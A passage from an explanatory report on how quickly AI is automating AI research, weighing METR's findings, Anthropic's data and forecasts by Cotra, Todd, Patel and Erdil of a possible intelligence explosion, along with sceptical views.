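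OpenAI's scores on capability indexes didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so one that predicts text better may gain less from extended reasoning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve a day earlier, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI progress. A company could improve its reinforcement learning a great deal without changing its loss at all.

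AI could take over most of the research work without outsiders seeing any change in the pace of progress. If ideas keep getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes in her fourth step, researchers need more and more help from AI just to continue at twice the old speed. If that help stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down again.

Anthropic expects gains to compound while people still choose the direction of research and judge the results. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall at today's level because none of the abilities it can measure has begun to level off. But it admits that exponential trends can turn out to be S-shaped curves. Its engineers also already produce code faster than people can review it.

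### Forecasts of an explosion

People who expect the acceleration to compound have drawn dramatic conclusions from METR's report. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

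These forecasts depend on extrapolating a compounding trend from at most a year of data. The absence of an obvious bottleneck somewhat supports them, but in many processes the next bottleneck becomes visible only after people remove the current one.

Researchers disagreed about this before the 2026 data appeared. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed on when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers had seen more of the evidence, but they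 had also chosen to work at companies that bet on rapid progress.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became much more confident that superintelligence was near. Earlier that year, he would have said it was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

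That advance is strong evidence that AI can produce ideas that leading experts missed. But a computer can check a formal proof, whereas a company may have to spend months and a lot of money to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

Ege Erdil, one of the economists who estimated the returns parameter, is much more cautious than Patel but does not dismiss an intelligence explosion within about two years. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

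Eryk Salvaggio questions whether "self-improvement" is the right description. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and judge the results, so METR's estimate describes how fast people and AI improve models together, not how fast AI would improve them alone. In the experiment he describes, agents working without that guidance continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

Anthropic has some evidence on how much human guidance still matters. Its models often chose a better next step than its researchers did when the researchers had gone wrong. In the same test on 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.
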